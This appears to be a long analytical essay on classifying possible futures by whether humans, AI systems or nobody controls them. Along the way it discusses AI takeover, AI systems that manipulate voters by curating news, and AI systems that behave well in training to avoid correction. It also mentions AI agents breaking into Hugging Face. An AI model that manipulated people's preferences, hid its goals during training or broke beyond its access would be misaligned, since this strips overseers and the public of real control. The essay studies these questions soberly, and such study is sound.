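Suppose a ruler links her brain to an AI system, and together they decide whether civilisation settles other planets quickly or slowly. Unlike the ruler in the loyal-agents case, she doesn't give orders to a separate system, so we can't check whether the AI obeys her.

We could instead test which part affects the decision. First we change what the ruler wants, leave the AI's goals alone, and see whether the decision changes. Then we restore her goals and change the AI's.

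| | Changing the AI's goals changes the decision | Changing the AI's goals makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the ruler's goals changes the decision | Both parts matter | The ruler decides |
| Changing the ruler's goals makes no difference | The AI decides | No answer yet |

The result of this test can depend on the goals the two parts start with. Suppose civilisation expands quickly only if both parts want it to. If both do, changing either one's goals slows the expansion, so both matter. If both want to expand slowly, changing only one's goals has no effect, so neither seems to matter. We would have to repeat the test from several starting points and sometimes change both parts' goals at once. Even then, we would learn only that the two parts decide jointly, which doesn't put the world in either the human or the AI branch.

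We also have to wait long enough after changing the ruler's goals to see whether the change lasts. If the AI talked her out of the new goals within a week, the decision would belong to the AI. If the AI adopted every new goal she had, the decision would be hers. But if she and the AI each adjusted to the other until they agreed, the result might depend on which of them adjusted first.

The test fails completely if the person and the AI system no longer have separate goals. After years of sharing memories and plans, they might have a single set of wishes, stored partly in neurons and partly in chips. We would then have to ask whether the merged mind is human. Continuity and descent don't settle this, because the merged mind grew out of both a person and an AI system.

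### The upload case

The much-altered copies in the upload case are AI systems if being human requires a living brain, but they are human if continuity with a human or descent from one is enough. If the criterion is values, the answer depends on how much their values have changed. If it is recognition, the answer depends on whether society decides to count them as human.

Suppose each software update preserves 99 per cent of whatever remains of the original person's traits. About 37 per cent would remain after 100 updates, and less than 1 per cent after 500. Any threshold for counting as human would be arbitrary. If we required at least half, for example, a copy would be human after 68 updates but not after 69, although the two versions would be almost identical.

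The argument about Dave's 100 months doesn't let us avoid a threshold here, because Dave's new parts worked exactly like the old ones, while these updates change how the mind works. Even if no single update stops a copy from being human, many updates together could, since small steps can add up to a change of kind. For example, some of our distant ancestors were fish, even though every animal belonged to the same species as its parents.

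Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a change to a wholly different mental design, as long as the change was gradual and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. If so, an upload might be the same person as someone born in 1990 but have almost nothing in common with any human alive today.

Descent from particular human minds is probably the most practical criterion for sorting futures, because the classification it gives doesn't change when values or laws do. It doesn't settle how to classify merged minds, though. By this criterion, the upload case belongs in the human branch if the uploads can act together, and in the nobody branch if they only compete. A serious drawback is that some worlds in the human branch could seem as alien to us as anything in the AI branch.

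## Whose values prevail, and how that differs from who is in control

Heavily altered uploads could keep a world in the human branch even if they wanted almost nothing that anyone alive today wants. Someone who finds that classification unhelpful might instead sort futures by whose values prevail. An agent's values prevail to the extent that the future turns out as the agent wants, regardless of who brings it about.

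Many people would find it more natural to sort futures by whose values prevail than by who is in control. They care whether the future contains happiness or cruelty, and may care who is in charge mainly because it affects those things. But agents with very different aims can all get what they want, even though rivals can't all have the power to settle the same question as they choose.

### Bob's bargain

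Grace's businessman, Bob, buys an AI system although he suspects that such systems will eventually control everything. Grace describes the result as a deal in which Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. We can make up some scores to show how it works:

| | Bob | The AI system's goals | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob doesn't buy the system | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Bob buys it | 8 | 10 | 0 |

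Buying the system benefits Bob and furthers the AI's goals, which exist only because someone built the system. The AI will take distant resources that Bob neither owns nor cares about, so the loss falls on everyone else.

Both Bob's values and the AI's prevail, so sorting by values puts this future in two classes. Grace points out that the disaster required both Bob's willingness to buy at other people's expense and an AI with goals that would spoil the future. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Businesses already buy petrol vehicles even when the people running them expect climate change to be catastrophic in a few hundred years.

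Bob got everything he asked for, which was only one thriving business. If we tried to get a single answer by asking whose values account for most of the resources, the AI would win easily, and Bob's values could never prevail because he wanted so little.

### Four combinations

Who is in control and whose values prevail can vary independently. The table shows this for a world council that represents everyone or, where there is no such council, for people in general.

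| | People's values prevail | People's values don't prevail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People are in control | The council chooses to settle space slowly, and the result is what people hoped for | The council turns everyone into uploads to make them happier, and the uploads feel nothing |
| People aren't in control | Competition happens to produce the world people wanted, or a steward gives it to them | The race case |

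The council that turned everyone into uploads got what it chose, and it could have left everyone as they were. By our working definition, it controlled whether people lived as uploads but not whether they were happy, because it couldn't tell which choice would make them happy. If the council's members became uploads too, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. An agent can control every question it decides, as the council did, and still not control the one it cares about. Power makes such mistakes more dangerous, since a weak agent with a bad plan will often fail to carry it out.

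An agent can also be wrong about its own values. A ruler might spend decades pursuing revenge, get it, and find that it gives her no satisfaction.

People who aren't in control can get what they want through luck or someone else's goodwill. We can distinguish luck, goodwill and control by asking what would happen if people came to want something different. If competition had happened to produce the world they wanted, it would continue as before and they would stop getting what they wanted. A steward acting out of goodwill would change the world to suit them, as long as it still cared about their wishes. If people were in control, they could change the world whether or not anyone else cared.

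### When AI systems shape what people want

Suppose 70 per cent of people want to settle other planets quickly, but the world's AI systems want to do it slowly. People would object if the systems refused to build the ships, so for 20 years the systems instead choose the news, films and lessons that people see, until only 10 per cent still want to go quickly. People then vote to go slowly, and the systems faithfully carry out the decision. The voters seem to be in control, and they get what they want.

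Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Dahl had looked for power in open disagreements, where one side gets its way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up for a decision. Lukes's "third dimension" is the ability to shape what other people want, so that they never disagree. By his account, the AI systems have power over the voters even though nobody complains.

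Our working definition leads to the same conclusion, because control includes setting goals. These people can't keep quick settlement as their goal, since the systems would talk them out of it. The systems can get either answer by persuading people to want it. If the systems act together, this world belongs in the AI branch.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power could miss this because it depends on how likely people are to reach each goal if they pursue it. These people would get quick settlement if they voted for it, even though they never would.

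But parents, teachers and advertisers all shape what people want. To separate harmful influence from ordinary influence, Lukes appealed to people's real interests, roughly what they would choose if they could decide for themselves. One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single steel company, waited until 1962. Lukes could reasonably assume that people in Gary didn't want to breathe poison. It is much harder to say how quickly people really want to settle other planets, and anyone who claims to know may be describing their own preference.

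Another test, which doesn't require us to know people's real interests, is to ask what people would have ended up wanting under AI systems with different goals. If people would have come to prefer quick settlement when the systems aimed for it, then people's preferences depend on the systems' goals. If the systems only gave people good evidence, people would probably have reached the same view whatever the systems' goals were. Nobody can rerun 20 years of history, but researchers could run a small version of this test by giving similar groups of people AI advisers with opposite goals and comparing what the groups want a year later.

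Even with a clear result, sorting futures by whose values prevail requires a theory of which changes of mind are legitimate. If only people's earlier wants count, honest persuasion defeats their values just as manipulation does. Many slaveholders' children, for instance, grew up expecting to own slaves, and it was no loss if someone convinced them that slavery was wrong. If only their later wants count, a manipulator can make any future count as one in which people's values prevail by changing what they want.

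### Could a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that human values may not do better under human control than under AI control if a single person or a small group seizes power. He calls the piece a rough research note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

He expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does, whereas developers can watch an AI system constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. But we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. Most people like friendship, love and games, while an AI might care about something alien, so its values could be far better or far worse than a typical person's.

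This uncertainty matters because we are comparing a person who would seize the world with an AI that would, rather than an average person with an average AI. Suppose five equally likely human rulers would produce futures worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and five equally likely AI rulers would produce futures worth 1, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

| Who would seize power | Average future under a human | Average future under an AI |
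| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of them | 5 | 6.8 |
| Only those who would score 3 or less | 3 | 1 |
| Humans who would score 3 or less, but any of the AI systems | 3 | 6.8 |

The AI systems are better on average, but if only the worst candidates seize power, the AI that does so is worse than the human. Davidson presents this as a reason to worry more about AI takeover, then argues that this reasoning is too simple. Whether an agent seizes power depends largely on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it would do with the world. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make a system that accepts human control, but they might still have partly succeeded in giving it decent goals. The last row of the table shows an extreme case of this.

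Davidson thinks people who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. But a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to hurt anyone, and might behave better once secure. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

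Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but he sees a serious weakness in his case. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward them for being productive rather than kind. A system with a strong urge to finish tasks on schedule might use the universe for something that people would find almost worthless.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, some commenters reject Davidson's starting point. They argue that a system clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because that would earn rewards and avoid correction, so its good behaviour would be very weak evidence about its goals. If they are right, most of the AI scores in the example should be near zero even before we ask which systems would seize power. Davidson's evidence also came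 from the friendly chatbots of January 2025. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have had bad final goals, but the incident shows that pleasant conversation is a poor guide to what an AI system will do when it works on its own.

Another commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction than a takeover by a human dictator. Most of what people want beyond food and safety, such as being loved or feared, involves other people. The commenter therefore thinks a dictator would probably keep some people alive, and their descendants might one day recover. Someone replies that conquerors have always needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI wouldn't, and might find artificial companions more appealing than human ones.

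The commenters also disagree about how far a dictator's cruelty would reach. One thinks few power-seekers care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe could turn out well. Another replies that people often have ugly opinions about how everyone else should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible might take all the distant matter and energy too.

Both branches could therefore contain wonderful worlds and terrible ones. Suppose a policy reduces the chance of AI takeover by 10 percentage points and increases the chance of a human dictatorship by the same amount. We can't tell whether this is an improvement without knowing what the AI systems and the dictators would be like. The AI takeovers that such a policy prevents may also differ from the average one. As one commenter notes, a little extra safety work matters most in worlds where alignment narrowly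 fails or succeeds, and an AI that people had almost aligned might share many of their values.

### The steward and the kind master

The steward can overrule everyone, but it gives people the future they want. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) implies that something is still wrong in such a world, because its people are unfree. Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave goes where he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he has to stay in the master's favour. In Pettit's view, the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at will, as the steward could with the people under it.

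Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. Over very long periods, though, even a tiny yearly chance of the steward turning against people would add up, so the yearly chance would have to be extremely small for interference to remain very unlikely.

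Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (2026) takes a results-based view of control. It distinguishes "successionism", which would let AI systems replace humans or trample on their interests, from "handoverism", which would put aligned AI systems in control because that may serve humans best. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a service provider that exists to help individuals achieve their goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, we would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

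Alexander also worries about leaving humans in control. Like Davidson and his co-authors on AI-enabled coups, he fears that AI could replace the workers and soldiers who might refuse to help a tyrant. Defenders of freedom would then have to defeat every attempted takeover, because a single success would be enough. Human control may therefore be a poor way to protect what humans value.

A weakness of the comparison with rubbish collection is that people largely agree about what a clean street looks like, but they disagree about how to divide land or how quickly to settle other planets. A steward can't give everyone what they want, so it has to decide whose wishes to override. Even if it decided wisely and fairly, it would be ruling people as well as serving them.

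C. S. Lewis, whom Worstall quotes in *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, thought that tyranny for its victims' own good might be the most oppressive kind, because a tyrant whose conscience approves never stops. This warning applies better to an AI that does what it thinks is good for people than to a steward that follows their wishes. But a steward could easily become such an AI if it began to correct those wishes.

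Suppose instead that the steward could never stop serving people's wishes. The results-based view would then give little reason for concern. Pettit's objection would also be much weaker, because a steward that can't refuse has no will to impose. If people could agree on what to ask for, they would control it, just as the ruler in the loyal-agents case controls AI systems whose obedience nothing can change.

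The actual steward could stop, and people would have no way to make it resume. Because the steward can settle where civilisation goes and people can't, this case belongs in the AI branch, even though people's values prevail in it.

### Arguments about handover in late 2026

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI community regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he wouldn't prefer it, but that he saw no other option and it was better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her account is weak evidence of how common the view is.

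Teslo quotes the strongest of Alexander's proposals, in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could verify that it was benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. A worldwide vote could let those who took part consent, but later generations would have no more say than people living under the founders' charter.

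In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI, objects to rule by AI even if the AI were proven benevolent. He compares people under such rule to passengers in a very nice car who can't choose where it goes. He argues that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgment, and they shouldn't lose it to a wiser machine either, though he doesn't claim that humans would govern better. He accepts that nobody controls the world today and that it is hard to describe how people could stay in charge alongside far more intelligent systems. He wants to preserve human "primacy", meaning that no other species seriously competes with humans for control over resources. By our definitions, primacy could be enormous influence without control.

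OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also rejected handover. "People should always be in control of the future," he wrote in a post that The Tribune quoted in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* on 4 November. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want other leading developers to make the same commitment.

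Altman and Brockman argue that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore propose limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would set them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to show that they could monitor their systems reliably. Monitoring would help people notice a problem, but they would also need to be able to stop it.

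So far this is only a proposal, and it comes from a company that sells the technology it wants to limit. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it wants shared standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

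The commitment would rule out the steward's world, however happy people were in it. It wouldn't by itself rule out the loyal-agents case, where a person is in control. But OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* calls for a balance of power in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest, which would also rule out a single ruler. Nobody could determine where civilisation went unless the actors in such a balance could reach agreements and keep them.

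## Which definitions make the three branches exclusive and exhaustive

A balance of power between humans and AI systems could count as human control, AI control or neither, depending on how we define control. Forecasters who divide 100 per cent among the three branches need a definition that makes them exclusive and exhaustive, so that every world belongs in exactly one.

### Two agents can't control the same question

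*On Controllability of AI* (2020) assumes that "AI in control means that humans are not". We can prove this for a single question.

Suppose A and B are separate agents, and the question is whether people survive. If A had an option that ensured survival whatever B did, and B had an option that ensured extinction whatever A did, they could both choose those options, and people would both survive and die out, which is impossible. So if A can ensure survival, B can't ensure extinction. By the same reasoning, if A can ensure extinction, B can't ensure survival. If A can ensure whichever outcome it chooses, then B can't ensure either one, so A and B can't both control the question.

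The proof also works if control only has to be reliable. Suppose each agent can get the answer it wants with probability at least r, whatever the other does. If A tries for survival and B tries for extinction, then:

$$r + r \le P(\text{survival}) + P(\text{extinction}) = 1$$

So r can't be more than 1/2. At most one of them is in control if we require 90 per cent reliability, but both could be if we counted 40 per cent as reliable.

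The proof depends on the words "whatever the other does". In the steward case, people reliably get the future they ask for as long as the steward behaves normally, and the steward could reliably bring about any of those futures itself. If we judged each by how the other normally behaves, both would be in control. People fail the "whatever the other does" test because they wouldn't get the future they ask for if the steward resisted.

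The proof also assumes that A and B can make opposing choices. A ruler and an army that can't disobey her can both settle who governs a province, because the army never chooses against her. A council of humans and AI systems might also control a question that neither group could settle without the other. The proof shows only that humans and AI systems can't each control the same question independently.

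### The future is more than one question

"Who controls the future?" combines many questions, and different agents can control the answers to different ones. Suppose the answers to ten questions determine the future, and either humans or AI systems control each answer. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide control between them.

If controlling the future means controlling at least one question, both sides control it in 1,022 of these worlds, so the branches aren't exclusive. If it means controlling all ten, neither side controls the future in those 1,022 worlds, so they all fall into the nobody branch, even though one side or the other controls each question.

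We could instead ask who controls the most questions, but the answer would depend on how we counted them. Suppose humans control three questions about life on Earth, and AI systems control one question, about what happens on the other planets, so humans lead three to one. If we count each of the other seven planets as a separate question, AI systems lead seven to three, even though the world is the same.

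Critch and Tsimerman solve a similar problem by ordering their categories and assigning each scenario to the first one that fits. This makes any set of categories exclusive, but the order can affect the result. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30 per cent chance to worlds that AI systems control entirely, 30 to worlds that humans control entirely, 20 to a divided world that fits both branches, and 20 to the rest. The forecaster who checks the AI branch first reports 50 per cent for AI and 30 for humans, while the one who checks the human branch first reports the reverse.

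### A branch for whatever is left

Many lists of AI risks aren't both exclusive and exhaustive. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of such lists, found that many are broad but have overlapping categories, while others are short and leave risks out.

Fault trees are a standard engineering method for avoiding gaps in a classification. As Critch and Russell (2023) explain in *TASRA*, a fault tree starts with the failure to be avoided and repeatedly splits it by testing conditions. If the answers at each split cover every possibility, so do the final categories. For control over a question, we could ask whether humans control it and, if they don't, whether AI systems do. If neither does, the world goes in the nobody branch.

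The branches are then exhaustive only because "nobody" means "neither of the above". If we instead defined the nobody branch by what happens in it, for instance as worlds that competition shapes, a world where an asteroid killed everyone would fit none of the branches, and neither would the case of the founders' charter a thousand years after it was drafted.

Critch and Russell also warn that an exhaustive list can be useless. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would give every risk a place but teach us nothing. A leftover category has a milder form of this problem, because the worlds in it may have little in common.

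In one possible world, humans and AI systems sit on a council where each side can veto any use of the other planets. They have kept to their treaty for 500 years and renegotiate it every decade. Neither side can decide alone how the planets are used, so this world goes in the "nobody" branch, along with the race case. But the council can change course whenever both sides agree, while the rivals in the race can't stop even though they all want to.

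If a treaty among human governments works well enough to make them an organised group, their world belongs in the human branch. A treaty among AI systems can likewise put a world in the AI branch. The difficulty arises only for groups that include both humans and AI systems, because they fit neither branch.

### Should there be a fourth branch?

A fourth branch could hold worlds where humans and AI systems share control. A world would belong in it if a group containing both could reliably settle the question, but neither the humans nor the AI systems in the group could do so alone.

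The best reason to add this branch is that shared control and no control call for different precautions. Someone who expects a treaty with AI systems should work on ways to verify and enforce it, while someone who expects an endless race should work on making treaties possible. In a forecast with three branches, two forecasters who both give the "nobody" branch 30 per cent seem to agree, even if one gives 25 per cent to a treaty and 5 per cent to a race, and the other does the reverse.

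The fourth branch also lets "nobody" keep its ordinary meaning. Without that branch, if people had spent 500 years bargaining with AI systems over control of the other planets, we would have to say that nobody controlled those planets.

But adding a branch also creates new borders that are hard to draw. Assadi points out that even the line between a single government and several cooperating ones can be unclear. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). A worldwide confederation of humans and AI systems could be just as hard to classify. If its members often broke its rules, we would have to decide how many violations it takes before shared control counts as no control.

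The border with the AI branch is an even bigger problem. Humans might hold a veto that the AI systems could abolish at any time, which would make the case much like the steward's. To count as sharing control, humans must be able to keep their veto even if the AI systems want to remove it. And if almost any human contribution counted as sharing, the shared-control branch would include the other two. The ruler in the loyal-agents case can't govern without her machines, but they don't share control with her, because they can't refuse.

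A fourth branch wouldn't help with the divided-holdings case either, because humans and AI systems share control over only a few questions there.

These difficulties affect how to define the mixed-group branch more than whether to have one. Without it, mixed groups would go in the "nobody" branch, so anyone who wants a three-branch forecast can add the two figures together, whereas a reader can't recover the separate figures from a forecast that gives only their sum.

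### Full control of a named question

Under the working definition used so far, an agent controls the answer to a particular question if it can reliably bring about whichever answer it chooses. If the agent must be able to do this whatever others do, and the required reliability is above 50 per cent, the proof shows that the branches are exclusive.

This strictness leaves many worlds in the nobody branch. An AI system that could get its way 85 per cent of the time against all opposition would miss a 90 per cent threshold, so its world would fall in the same branch as one shaped purely by accident. The definition also determines who has control only for each question, not for a world as a whole.

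### More than half of the influence

We could instead measure each agent's share of the total influence, and say that an agent is in control if its share is more than half. Two agents can't both have more than half, so the branches are exclusive. They are exhaustive if the nobody branch includes every world in which no one has more than half.

The measure of influence has to produce shares that sum to one. The Shapley-Shubik index of voting power does this, but Dahl's differences in probability don't, since they gave 0.7 to the humans and 0.9 to the AI systems in the drafting example. Even with such a measure, having most of the influence may not be enough to settle anything. In the earlier example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the largest member has two-thirds of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index but can't pass a motion alone. If that member were an AI system and the others were groups of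 humans, a definition based on having most of the influence would put their world in the AI branch, but the stricter definition wouldn't.

The classification also depends on whose influence we count together. Suppose a billion unorganised people have 80 per cent of the influence over the future, about 0.00000008 per cent each, and one AI system has the rest. If we add up all human influence, humans have well over half and the world belongs in the human branch. If we require one organised agent to have more than half, nobody qualifies.

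Bales comes close to adding up human influence in his account of disenfranchisement, which counts even a lone dictator's influence as humanity's. He also says that AI systems that steered civilisation by changing what people want wouldn't disenfranchise humanity in this sense, although they would raise similar concerns. His account suits his purpose of describing what humanity might lose, but it is less suitable for deciding who has gained control.

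Adding up influence also leaves the nobody branch almost empty. If all influence belongs to either humans or AI systems, one side has more than half unless they tie. The race case would then fall in the human or the AI branch, even though none of the rivals can change the result. We could avoid this by assigning a share of the influence to chance, but we would need a way to calculate that share.

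The choice of index matters too. Suppose that the 80 and 20 per cent in the example are shares of votes, and that a simple majority decides. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, the AI system is the pivot if it joins when the people ahead of it hold between 30 and 50 per cent of all votes. Since they could hold anything from 0 to 80 per cent, the AI system's share of power is:

$$\frac{50 - 30}{80} = 25\%$$

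The people have the other 75 per cent between them. Under the Banzhaf index, the AI system has almost all the power, because a billion people who voted independently at random would split almost exactly in half, and its votes would decide the result. The same world could therefore go in any of the three branches:

| Index | Adding up each side's influence | Requiring one organised agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
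| Shapley-Shubik | Human | Nobody |
| Banzhaf | AI | AI |

Measures of how much control humans keep also don't show whether AI systems have the rest or nobody does. For example, Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 34 imagined futures by how much control humans retain and how well they fare. Such a map can show that humans have very little control in a particular future, but not whether anyone else has it.

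### Authorship of the goals

If control is defined by authorship, it belongs to whoever chose the goals that govern the future, even if they can no longer change them. Assadi credits humanity with the founders' charter for a similar reason.

Authorship is an appealing way to sort worlds by how they began, because it distinguishes a permanent charter that humans wrote from one that misaligned AI systems wrote.

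Goals can have several authors. If AI systems drafted half of a charter and humans drafted the other half, the world would belong in both branches. We could credit whoever had the final say, but that might be someone who signed the charter without being able to understand it.

Goals also come from earlier goals. People build and train AI systems, so every goal an AI system has depends on something people did. If that were enough to make people the authors, every AI takeover would count as human control. People must therefore count as authors only if they chose the goals deliberately and understood roughly what would follow from them. Some worlds will have no author because competition or accident determined what happened, and these go in the nobody branch.

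### Six choices, in order

Whichever definition we use, we have to make six choices before we can sort a world.

1. **Name the question and its possible answers.** "Who uses the resources beyond Earth?" is specific enough to start with, while "Who controls the future?" isn't.

2. **Set a date, and say how long control must last.** The answer can differ between the day a charter is written and a thousand years later.

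3. **Choose between de facto and de jure control.** In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, AI systems first serve as advisers to human politicians, who all but promise to approve whatever they recommend. Some countries later let AI systems hold office themselves. De facto control may pass to the AI systems years before de jure control does.

4. **Adopt a rule for proxies.** A reasonable one is to treat what a proxy does as its principal's doing if the principal could reliably have made it do something else.

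5. **Decide who counts as human.** Descent from particular human minds is one possible criterion, and a living human brain is another.

6. **Set the threshold.** This could be 90 per cent reliability for full control or half of the total for influence. For authorship, it is how well the authors must have understood what their goals would lead to.

We can then look for an agent that meets the threshold. If it consists of humans, the world goes in the human branch, and if it consists of AI systems, the world goes in the AI branch. If it is a group that needs both humans and AI systems to meet the threshold, the world goes in the shared branch, if there is one. Otherwise, the world goes in the nobody branch.

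We have to apply the rule for proxies before deciding who is human. Otherwise, we might put the loyal-agents case in the AI branch because machines do all the governing, without asking whose orders they follow.

### Verdicts on the seven cases

The next table applies the three definitions to the seven cases, with two columns for the ways of counting influence. The question is who will use the resources beyond Earth a thousand years from now. Control means de facto control, the proxy rule above applies, and uploads count as human by descent.

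A few cases need extra assumptions. In the figurehead and divided-holdings cases, the AI systems share an aim and act together. The uploads also act together. In the race case, each owner can redirect their own firm's AI systems, but the rivals can't make a lasting agreement. The steward's makers deliberately gave it the aim of serving people.

| Case | Full control | Influence, added up | Influence, one organised agent | Authorship |
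| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figurehead | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Loyal agents | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Divided holdings | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Race | Nobody | Human | Nobody | Nobody |
| Founders' charter | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Human |
| Upload | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Steward | AI | AI | AI | Human |

The definitions give the same answer in four cases. They differ on the race because the owners have a lot of influence between them but no way to use it together. They also differ on the charter and the steward because humans chose the goals in both cases, but living people can't replace them.

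Agreement within a row can be misleading, though, because it depends on the six choices. Under full control, changing just one choice can move a case to another branch:

| Choice to change | Case that moves | Old branch | New branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask how people on Earth live | Divided holdings | AI | Human |
| Use the date of the drafting | Founders' charter | Nobody | Human |
| Count de jure control | Figurehead | AI | Human |
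| Treat proxies as acting for themselves | Loyal agents | Human | AI |
| Require a living human brain | Upload | Human | AI |
| Require near-certain success | Loyal agents | Human | Nobody, if the ruler's machines sometimes fail |

Two forecasters who adopt the same definition of control could therefore still disagree about most of the cases.

### Applying the choices to published schemes

Critch and Russell's taxonomy divides large-scale harms from AI into six types. A harm is of the first type if no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. The other five depend on what the creators expected and intended. The harm may be bigger than they expected, worse than they expected, a side effect they knowingly allowed, caused deliberately by criminals, or caused deliberately by states.

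These types are exhaustive and exclusive because a series of yes-or-no questions produces them. Critch and Russell designed the first type partly to catch cases that the others would miss, so it serves some of the same purpose as "nobody" in sorting by control. They criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for missing such cases, because it assumed that an AI system's creators have a single intention. Two or more AI systems with different makers might cause a disaster that fits no single creator's intention.

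But the taxonomy sorts harms by who is accountable for the technology, not by who ends up in control. An AI takeover could count as a harm that was bigger than expected, if a research prototype escaped from a laboratory, or as a side effect that a company allowed for profit.

One type can also include several branches. The first type, for example, includes Critch and Russell's version of Critch's story about automated companies that people can no longer follow or stop. The companies' human boards still have de jure control, but nobody has de facto control unless the companies can act together. In the best ending, people organise a shutdown and endure decades of hardship, which would later put humans back in control.

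*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises, in a line or two each, the twelve possible outcomes that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. Some are easy to assign to a branch. In "Conquerors", AI takes control and gets rid of humanity, and in "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. Both belong in the AI branch. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans certain AI research, so humans control at least that research. In "Self-destruction", humanity drives itself extinct before anyone builds superintelligence, which leaves nobody in control.

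Others depend on the six choices:

- In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI prevents anyone from building another one and otherwise interferes as little as it can. If the question is whether anyone builds another superintelligence, this world belongs in the AI branch. On many other questions, humans could be in control.

- "Protector God" describes an almost all-powerful AI that makes people happy while preserving their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. This is much like the steward case, except that people may not know they have a steward. It belongs in the AI branch under full control, but perhaps in the human branch under authorship.

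- In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. They are in control only if it couldn't escape, or talk them into wanting what it wants.

- In "Libertarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully thanks to property rights. If an organised group of humans and AI systems upholds those rights and could change them, they share control. If the rights survive only because no one can afford to break them, nobody is in control.

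Tegmark's list of twelve scenarios isn't exhaustive if used to sort futures by who controls them. None of the summaries describes a world that competition between AI-run organisations keeps pushing in a direction nobody wants. The list didn't need to include this race case to start a discussion, which was its purpose, but a forecaster who divided 100 per cent among the twelve scenarios couldn't assign it any probability.

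*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' predictions rather than outcomes. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds superintelligent AI will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of such an AI, and the replacement doctrine is that AI will take over many jobs without overturning the existing economic and political order. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are "sometimes porous" and that many experts hedge.

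The dominance doctrine mostly corresponds to the human branch, because it assumes that the people who build the AI can keep control of it. Even if a rogue engineer seized power from them through a secret backdoor, a human would still be in charge. The extinction doctrine also includes permanent subjugation, the collapse of civilisation and a gradual handover of decisions, so it covers worlds in both the AI and nobody branches. The replacement doctrine is about how much AI changes, which doesn't determine who controls the long-run future.

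The three doctrines also leave out some possible outcomes. Suppose two countries build superintelligent AI at about the same time, keep it under control and transform the world's economy, but neither can overpower the other. An expert who expected this wouldn't fit any of the doctrines, because no one dominates, humanity hasn't lost control of its AI, and the old order is gone.

### Do vague borders do any harm?

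Most useful categories have vague borders. We can talk sensibly about children and adults even though no exact day separates the two. Critch and Russell say that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions, and Tegmark's scenarios can do both without sharp borders. For example, someone can try to prevent a race between AI companies without knowing exactly when such a race becomes a treaty.

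This is a good reply to anyone who wants every discussion of AI to begin with a list of definitions, but it works less well for forecasts. Someone who divides 100 per cent among the branches has to assign every possible world to one of them, including the borderline ones.

Suppose a forecaster gives 40 per cent to worlds that clearly belong in the AI branch, 25 to clearly human ones, 15 to ones that clearly nobody controls and 20 to borderline cases. Depending on how she classifies the borderline cases, she could report anything from 40 to 60 per cent for the AI branch. A new safety policy might reduce the true risk by 5 percentage points, and a small change in how she used the word "control" could hide all of that improvement. The vagueness would matter little if the borderline cases had a combined probability of only 1 per cent, but cases such as figureheads, stewards and treaties with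 AI systems aren't obviously that unlikely.

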